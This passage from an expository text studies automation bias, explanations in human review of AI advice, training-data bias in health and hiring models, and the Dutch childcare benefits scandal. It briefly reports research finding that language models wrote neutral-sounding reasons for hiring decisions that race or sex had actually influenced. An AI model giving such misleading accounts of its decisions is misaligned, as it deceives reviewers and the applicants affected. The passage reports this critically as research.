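Suppose the network is right about 900 of 1,000 applications. The clerk corrects half of its 100 errors, but she also overrules it in 10% of the cases it got right, which adds 90 new errors. The bank ends up with 140 errors instead of 100. A manager who counted only the errors she caught would wrongly conclude that her reviews helped.

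Let p be the share of the system's results that are right, w the share of wrong advice the clerk accepts, and r the share of right advice she rejects. For a yes-or-no decision, the final accuracy is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − w)

so her review helps only if (1 − p)(1 − w) is greater than pr. If she catches half the errors of a system that is right 90% of the time, she can afford to overrule about 5.6% of its right results. If the system is right 99% of the time, she can afford only 0.5%. A better system therefore needs a much more selective overseer.

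Experiments that measure only one kind of mistake can mislead. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the AI's advice was always correct, so anything that made them trust it more would have looked like an improvement.

### Seeing the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it fails. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Some could see its formula and others saw only its estimates. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same estimates, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

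The simplest formula used only floor area and bathrooms, adding $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. It worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments. The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added an absurd $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. The result was the same when another 750 people did the task with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

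The people who saw the simple formula did understand the model better, in that they predicted its estimates more accurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the figures on the screen distracted them from the strange apartment. Working out the model's estimate in advance may also have anchored them to it.

On ordinary apartments, participants made the opposite mistake of relying on the model too little. The model improved their estimates, but they would have done better on average by copying its predictions than by adjusting them. Seeing the model's simple formula didn't make them follow its predictions more closely.

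However, the researchers themselves found the bathroom problem by reading the formula, and they designed the test apartment to exploit it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A doctor spotted the asthma rule in the pneumonia model in much the same way. So a readable model can help people find faults if they study it beforehand, even if it doesn't help people working through one case after another.

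### Explanations that persuade

Nobody can work out why a large neural network gave a result just by reading the network, so developers often add a post-hoc explanation to each result. Several early studies reported that people made better decisions with such explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. People could have improved that much just by deferring to the AI more often.

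Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer to the logic question.

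On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, which is no real difference.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught participants to be careful. Participants also learned the right answer after every review, but a bank clerk would not get that feedback.

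The researchers also tested a display that showed the case for the AI's answer and the case for the alternative when the AI was unsure. People deferred less to these doubtful answers, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves and were no more accurate overall.

A persuasive explanation, like the bank chatbot's reply, may not match what the model did. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such an explanation can give people unjustified confidence.

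### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals might be more careful than people recruited online to judge beer reviews, who have little training and little at stake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, they gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

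With a standard model and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level. With a model that the researchers had made systematically biased, it fell 11.3 points below that level, and explanations did not prevent the decline. By these figures, a hospital would need to be roughly 72% sure that its model was sound to expect the advice to improve accuracy. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concludes that researchers need to develop better explanation tools.

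The clinicians read case descriptions and couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague, so they may have relied on the AI more than they would at work. Still, this experiment comes closest to testing hospitals' promise that a clinician will check the result, and the check failed when the result was wrong.

Explanations haven't added much to good advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

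### What recent experiments add

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on how people check an AI's work when it comes with no explanation. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

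Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the others did, presumably because rejecting a figure took more work. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and how long they took. The requirement looks harmful if only missed errors are counted, and Beck and colleagues present it as harmful in their summary.

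How often people caught errors depended heavily on what they needed to know to spot them. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were on every screen. In another case, only 21% of people accepted a correct figure that they needed to know a technical distinction to recognize as correct. A bank clerk might similarly be good at spotting a mistyped date but poor at spotting a bad inference about who will repay a loan.

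Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be sceptical, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates based on American criminal records. The participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, which is not a significant difference.

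Agreement alone doesn't show how many errors people caught, but we can calculate it for this experiment because the researchers made exactly half the recommendations right. If a is the share of right advice that people accepted and w the share of wrong advice they accepted, then agreement is (a + w)/2 and accuracy is (a + 1 − w)/2. Solving for a and w gives the last two rows of the table.

| | Without charts | With charts |
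|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Decided correctly | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 49% | 47% |
| Rejected right advice | 32% | 34% |

So people seem to have become slightly more suspicious of all the advice, right and wrong. The charts could hardly have helped them tell which recommendations were wrong, because they came from a random-number generator and were unrelated to the errors. We can't learn from this experiment how people would use a true account of an AI's bias.

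Daish and colleagues also report that the charts made decisions fairer, but the evidence is weak because the results are close to what chance would produce. On average, participants' accuracy for Black and white candidates differed by 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts. But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with both, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter. However, an unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points.

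In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 12 ward managers and four nurses as they considered an AI's suggested changes to a hospital shift plan. Some suggestions came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". When a reason was shown, the median share of time spent looking at the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%.

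Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by hand. But people may equally have checked less when they still needed to, since a change that fixes overstaffing on Tuesday could still put the wrong person on the night shift. They accepted about the same number of suggestions either way, 4.44 out of six without reasons and 4.50 with them. The researchers didn't measure whether people accepted the right ones, so we don't know if checking the plan less did any harm.

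### Do experts resist bad advice?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of how people use AI to interpret data. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own field. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that clinicians can often choose a treatment directly from the patient's data, so they can compare their own choice with the AI's advice.

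This qualification is serious because many of the best-known experiments used people with no expertise in the task. It also fits what Beck and colleagues found about errors that took special knowledge to catch. But a count of nine against four treats small and large studies alike, and the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were diagnosing the kind of patient they see at work. Expertise probably helps most when the expert can reach an answer without the AI, and it may help less in hard cases, when a hospital most wants the AI's advice.

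There is also evidence that people reject AI advice too often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. In both groups, people were significantly more likely to ignore correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

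These participants had committed themselves before they saw the advice, which may be why so few followed it when it was wrong. The experiment also left out a second form of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

### What helps

Having people decide before they see the advice is one of the more promising changes. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people price all twelve apartments before learning about the model. Afterwards, people who saw the model's formula were as good at correcting its large mistakes as people who didn't. The researchers think estimating first made people look properly at each apartment. The evidence for this benefit comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways, so it is suggestive at best.

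Researchers call this sort of measure cognitive forcing because it makes people think a case through instead of reacting to the machine's answer. The insurer Buijsman describes takes the idea about as far as it can go by having employees assess claims without any help from the AI, but it gives up much of the time the AI could save.

Warning people about unusual cases is a quicker way to help them catch errors. In the fourth experiment, 800 people priced apartments, and a randomly chosen half saw a message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model more, and those who saw its formula no longer did worse than those who didn't. The researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, but a bank would need software to flag unusual applications, and that software would miss some.

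Some systems withhold predictions when their confidence is low, which researchers call *selective prediction*. This should spare people the least reliable predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that it reduced the overall harm from automation bias among clinicians, but that they missed more cases of illness. Perhaps some of them took the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient was not ill.

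Showing how uncertain the system is can also backfire. Rollwagen and colleagues added shaded bands to their staffing forecasts, with wider bands for less certain forecasts. Many participants could not pick out the most or least certain days, and their confidence in their own decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Bansal's participants, however, did well with a plain percentage beside the answer.

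Easy access to evidence seems more useful than a better explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people judged factual claims with an AI's help and could easily open the underlying evidence. They consistently used it to check the AI. When the AI also gave a written explanation, they opened the evidence less often, though they went back to it if the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. People may therefore be less likely to check the AI when a bad explanation looks good.

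The same arrangement would help the car buyer's clerk. If the network's screen showed "short time in current job" and linked to the scanned employment letter, she could see in a few seconds that the applicant had been there for eight years. She could not look up whether the applicant will repay, so the arrangement works much less well for predictions than for mistakes of fact.

Making people personally answerable for their decisions may also help. Bengio and colleagues list accountability, the task and the design of the screen among the things that affect the strength of automation bias. Accountability differs from paying people for accuracy, which had no effect in Beck's experiment. But it could also make people defer more. If the bank blames the clerk when she overrules the network and a borrower defaults, but never when she accepts a wrong refusal, she will learn to go along with the network.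 For accountability to improve her decisions, the bank would have to check some of the refusals she approved.

### Oversight or only confidence?

The experiments give little reason to think that explanations restore human oversight. In most of them, people caught no more errors with explanations than without, and in some they caught fewer. The exceptions, such as Bansal's experiment with book reviews, involved mistakes that people could have recognized without an explanation.

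The evidence that explanations make people overconfident is mixed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were slightly more confident in the simple readable model in the first experiment but not in the second, and the ward staff were no more confident with reasons than without them. Explanations more consistently make people feel helped. On Bansal's beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it came with the best explanations, against 57% when it showed only its confidence, although their accuracy was about the same. If a hospital asked its staff whether they liked the explanations, it could easily mistake a favourable answer for evidence of safety.

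Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They argue that an overseer must be able to recognize that something is wrong and act on it. They would also divide the work among several people, so that a clerk checks individual results while someone else looks for patterns across thousands of them.

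An institution that relies on human review should therefore test that review. It could slip cases with known answers into the clerk's ordinary work and count how often she accepts wrong advice from the network and how often she rejects correct advice. Without those figures, it doesn't know whether she is improving the network's decisions or making them worse.

None of these experiments tests the kind of explanation Vredenburgh wants, which is given to the person the decision affects. The car buyer knows how long she has been in her job, and she has a much stronger motive than the clerk to look for a mistake. She might catch an error that a reviewer with two hundred other files would miss.

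## How biased training data causes harm

A model is biased against a group if its errors systematically count against that group's members. A clerk who reviews one application at a time can hardly detect this bias, because it shows up only when someone compares many decisions. Developers seldom intend it, and the model usually learns it from its training data in one of four ways.

### Four routes from data to unfair results

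The data may include too few people from some group. Fitting a model means lowering the total penalty over all the examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a developer fits a heart-attack model to the records of 980 men and 20 women. One adjustment lowers the average penalty by 0.01 for the men and raises it by 0.3 for the women. The total changes by −9.8 + 6 = −3.8, so the computer keeps the adjustment, although it makes the model much worse for women. *Digital health promotion* points to real heart trials that favoured men as participants.

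Records can also be plentiful and still describe unfair decisions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts how Amazon's internal recruiting tool learned to penalize résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained it on past hiring records, which men dominated. Deleting each applicant's sex from those records would not have solved the problem, since the word would still have indicated it. Records from more women would improve the heart-attack model, but ten more years of the same hiring decisions would only have strengthened the recruiting tool's preference for men.

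A model's decisions can also create the data it learns from next. For example, a city might have two neighbourhoods with equal amounts of crime, and ten police patrols that each record ten offences a year wherever they go. If the city starts with six patrols in the north and four in the south, it will record 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south. A model fitted to those records will recommend the same split, and the next year's records will seem to confirm it. If the city instead moves one more patrol each year to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, the south will have no patrols and no recorded crime by the fifth year. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a simulation with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The policing algorithm would have concentrated police in a few mostly poor and non-white areas, although survey data suggested that people used drugs all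 over the city.

Finally, accurate records may measure the wrong thing. Developers can only train a model to predict what someone has recorded, so the target label is often a stand-in for what users care about. Employers want good workers but have supervisors' ratings, and police want to prevent crime but have arrest records. The best-documented case of a bad stand-in comes from American health care.

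### The algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that chose patients for extra help, such as additional appointments and nurses to coordinate their care. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45%.

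The researchers compared 43,539 white patients with 6,079 Black patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, the Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and the white patients had 3.8. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

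To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a selection with no such gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (This is the share of selected patients who were Black, not the share of Black patients whom the software selected.)

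The bias was easy to miss because it appeared only when someone compared the scores with how ill people were. Black patients made up only 11.9% of the sample, so the original software was selecting them at a higher rate than white patients. An inspector who compared only selection rates would have concluded that it favoured Black patients, and one who checked its cost predictions would have found it fair.

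The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

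Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. That was still far below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The 46.5% is better read as a measure of the size of the gap than as what a better model would have achieved.

Doctors made the final choice for most patients, but they corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have made it 26.9%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a likely reason: clinicians see a model's results one patient at a time, so they can't judge how it performs across a population.

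Obermeyer and colleagues got their data from a hospital that used the software, not from the manufacturer. The hospital held the scores, the insurance claims behind them and the patients' medical records. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. So a developer's secrecy doesn't have to stop an investigation if an organization that uses the software has kept good records and will share them.

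When the researchers approached the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this difference by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers began working together to use a better label in a later version.

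These past cases can't show how health software behaves today, but they did change what people check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, from 2022, opens with the question of whether what a model predicts is a fair proxy for what patients need. Routine checking was slower to arrive. In 2024 *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that there was still no agreed numerical method for testing models already in use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, returned to the cost example with a method for comparing possible labels. The method needed only 1,024 patients' records to identify the least biased label, so a hospital could run such a check before anyone trained a full model.

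### What tests of hiring models find now

Most of the recent evidence on bias in language models concerns hiring. Researchers borrow a method from field experiments in which employers receive pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Bommasani and colleagues re-examined one such experiment, with 83,000 invented applications, in which employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often.

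Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 language models 24,024 such pairs and asked for yes-or-no decisions on phone interviews. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved interviews for White names 2.12 percentage points more often, or about 21 more interviews per 1,000 applications. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove the old bias overcorrected at first, but they didn't test this.

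Older figures therefore need a date beside them. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. That study tested systems that rank documents by similarity, not the chatbots that employers can use now.

The direction of bias can also depend on the combination of race and sex. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Someone who averaged the results for all Black applicants could have missed this.

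A model's bias can also depend on the details in its prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models told not to discriminate showed almost no bias in a simple screening task. When the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer that tested only the simple version would have wrongly concluded that the instruction prevented bias.

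Newer models seem less biased, at least in how they respond to names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 36 planned comparisons between groups and found no difference in any of them after correcting for the number of comparisons. Being first on the list helped candidates about as much as any demographic difference did. When the models rated applications one at a time, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

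The study used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, and it could have missed a modest bias in the rankings of borrowers and patients. Models given the same application under four names ranked all four equally every time, and when asked later what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness. Those ties are weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings in which the candidates also differed in quality.

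Testing a model on several kinds of output can reveal gaps that a yes-or-no answer hides. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or about $600 to $1,700 a year on a salary of $60,000. But the male versions also contained words like "decisive" where the female ones had words like "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

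Some biases involve factors other than race or sex. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that recent models had become less biased by race and gender but were still biased by educational background. Developers may have mainly removed the biases that researchers kept testing for.

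There is little evidence that current models generally penalize Black or female names in hiring, but good evidence that they have small biases whose direction varies with the model, the task and the wording. Even a small bias matters if many employers use the same model.

### When a person has the last word

Employers often have a person review the AI's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led from the University of Washington, tested whether that person would correct a biased system. The researchers recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves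 to control the amount of bias.

For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when the AI recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, based on real systems, it favoured White candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time.

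The 90% makes the bias look more extreme than it was, because anyone who picked three of the four good candidates had to favour one group. Favouring White candidates meant choosing both of them and one of the others. Even so, equally good candidates had very different chances of an interview. The 90% implies a chance of about 95% for each White candidate and about 55% for each of the others, compared with 75% for everyone without the AI.

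Participants who said the recommendations were poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but the individual comparisons were too uncertain to rely on.

The experiment probably made the AI's advice unusually easy to follow, because the four candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by accepting its recommendations. The clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues misled with a biased model had a right answer to find. A recruiter with one clearly better candidate would also have one, and might resist the AI's advice. But each participant saw only one set of candidates at each level of bias, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Recruiters who fill one job at a time may be in a similar position.

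### Bias that grows between people and AI

People who use a biased system may also make more biased judgements themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

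Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on those answers, and its output was "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then did the task with the network, giving their own answer, seeing the network's output, and then having the chance to change their answer. Their first answers were "more sad" 50% of the time before they worked with the network. By the last block of trials, this had risen to 61%, even though they gave these answers before seeing the network's output for each set.

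The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. Suppose the labels are random, but 53% of them are "sad". Answering "sad" every time then matches 53% of the labels, more than any other rule would. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, it answered "sad" every time. When they used correct labels and switched only 3% of them to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. A developer who trains a model on inconsistent human judgements, such as different managers' ratings of staff, might therefore get a model more biased than the managers.

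The effect was weaker when participants believed the network's answers came from a person. They ended at 55%, and participants who knew they were seeing real people's answers didn't become more biased.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Among those who then looked at the generated images, the share who picked the White man rose from 32% to 38%. It didn't rise among those who looked at abstract patterns instead.

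These experiments show how a loop could start. Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the newly biased participants' answers, so they don't know how far the loop would go, and they don't know how long the effect lasts. The same process can also help, since when people worked with an accurate algorithm, their own estimates became more accurate.

### Why a model can't be fair by every measure

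Removing bias requires deciding what an unbiased model would do. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* lists several common measures of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive predictions equally often in each group. Equalized odds requires it to identify the same share of true cases in each group and to wrongly flag the same share of people who are not true cases. Another common requirement is that predictions should be right equally often in each group.

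These conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning the outcome is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups and refuses anyone its model predicts will default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 4 |
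| Refusals that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Defaulters refused | 80% | 80% |
| Good borrowers refused | 20% | 5% |

The bank can defend itself by pointing out that 80% of its refusals are right in both groups. But a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The bank could make these rates equal by refusing 16 good borrowers in group B instead of 4. Then only 16 of its 32 refusals in group B would be right, or 50%, compared with 80% in group A.

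No adjustment avoids this. If d is a group's default rate, t the share of defaulters the model catches and v the share of refusals that are right, the share of good borrowers refused must be

t × d/(1 − d) × (1 − v)/v

If t and v are the same for both groups but d differs, the results must also differ, unless every refusal is right. Even a perfect model would violate demographic parity, because it would refuse half of group A and a fifth of group B.

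COMPAS, the risk tool the judge consulted in Loomis's case, led to a public dispute of this kind. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rearrest rates.

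Someone therefore has to decide which error matters most, and better engineering can't settle that. The base rates may also be unreliable, because an arrest is only a stand-in for a crime. If police watch one group more closely, part of the difference in base rates may come from using arrests as the label.

### Does opacity make bias worse?

People can measure bias without understanding the model. Gao and colleagues needed only the answers from 14 models, and Obermeyer and colleagues could have compared scores with illnesses just as well if the scores had come from a large neural network.

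A model that everyone understands can also be biased. If the hospital had predicted cost with a short formula, every doctor could have followed the arithmetic, but the same patients would have missed out, even though the formula would not have included race. A readable model makes a fault easier to spot only if the fault is visible in the formula, such as points deducted for the word "women's".

Opacity can hide the cause of bias, though it doesn't create bias by itself, and people who don't know the cause may choose the wrong remedy. If Obermeyer and colleagues had known only that Black patients were sicker at the same score, they might have blamed a shortage of Black patients in the training data and asked for more data on them. That would have done little good, because the software already predicted Black patients' costs well. They found the cause because they knew what the label was and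 could compare patients' costs with their illnesses. Bone and colleagues likewise relied on Olmo's published training versions to trace its age bias.

Secrecy about data and labels is therefore a bigger obstacle than the complexity of the computation. A hospital can learn that its software predicts cost even if no one there understands the calculation.

Complexity still adds difficulties. A language model that reads a whole résumé can infer an applicant's race from her college, which a three-factor card can't do. Karvonen and Marks found that models wrote neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that race or sex had influenced, so a reviewer reading those reasons would have missed the bias.

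The researchers reduced these gaps by looking inside the models. They compared each model's internal activity on text about Black and White people, and about men and women, and identified the direction in which it differed. While the model assessed each applicant, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below one. The researchers didn't need to understand the rest of the model, but the method requires access to its internal calculations, which an employer doesn't have if it rents a closed model from another company.

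## Institutions that acted on scores they could not explain

Inquiries and court cases are better evidence than bias tests of how institutions use a model's results, because investigators can demand internal memos and question officials under oath. The fullest record comes from the Netherlands, where the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

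The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy regulator, investigated the office that pays it. The office pays in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, so many claims contain honest mistakes.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a machine-learning model that the tax office used from 2013 to choose which claims to check. The model learned from old claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it scored new claims by their risk of being inaccurate. An official then manually checked the claims with the highest scores. Inaccurate claims included honest mistakes as well as fraud, but the office often ignored that difference once it had found an error.

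One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office also kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the office still held these records for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, and that the regulator called this "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". Income mattered too, as households with less than €20,000 a year received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*.

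Some of the suspicion came from outside the model, because the tax office kept a secret blacklist of possible fraudsters based partly on unconfirmed tips. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, being on the list raised a parent's risk score, and people could not find out why they were on it. An unconfirmed tip could therefore lead to a high score that looked like separate evidence.

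The official who checked a high-scoring claim wasn't told why the model had flagged it, so she couldn't know whether the cause was a strange invoice or a foreign passport. If the screen had given "not Dutch" as the reason, she might have complained, or at least realized that the score was no evidence against the family. Without a reason, she had to search the whole file for something wrong, and a year of contracts, invoices and bank statements often contains a mistake.

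Even a small mistake could ruin a family. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the state paid €10,000, and the mother could prove she had paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share but not the rest. The tax office read the law as requiring her to repay the full €10,000. If it also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused her an ordinary payment plan.

Parents could object, but seldom had the information to do it well. Some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The head of the privacy regulator later described the court's rulings as "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

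### How the fault came out

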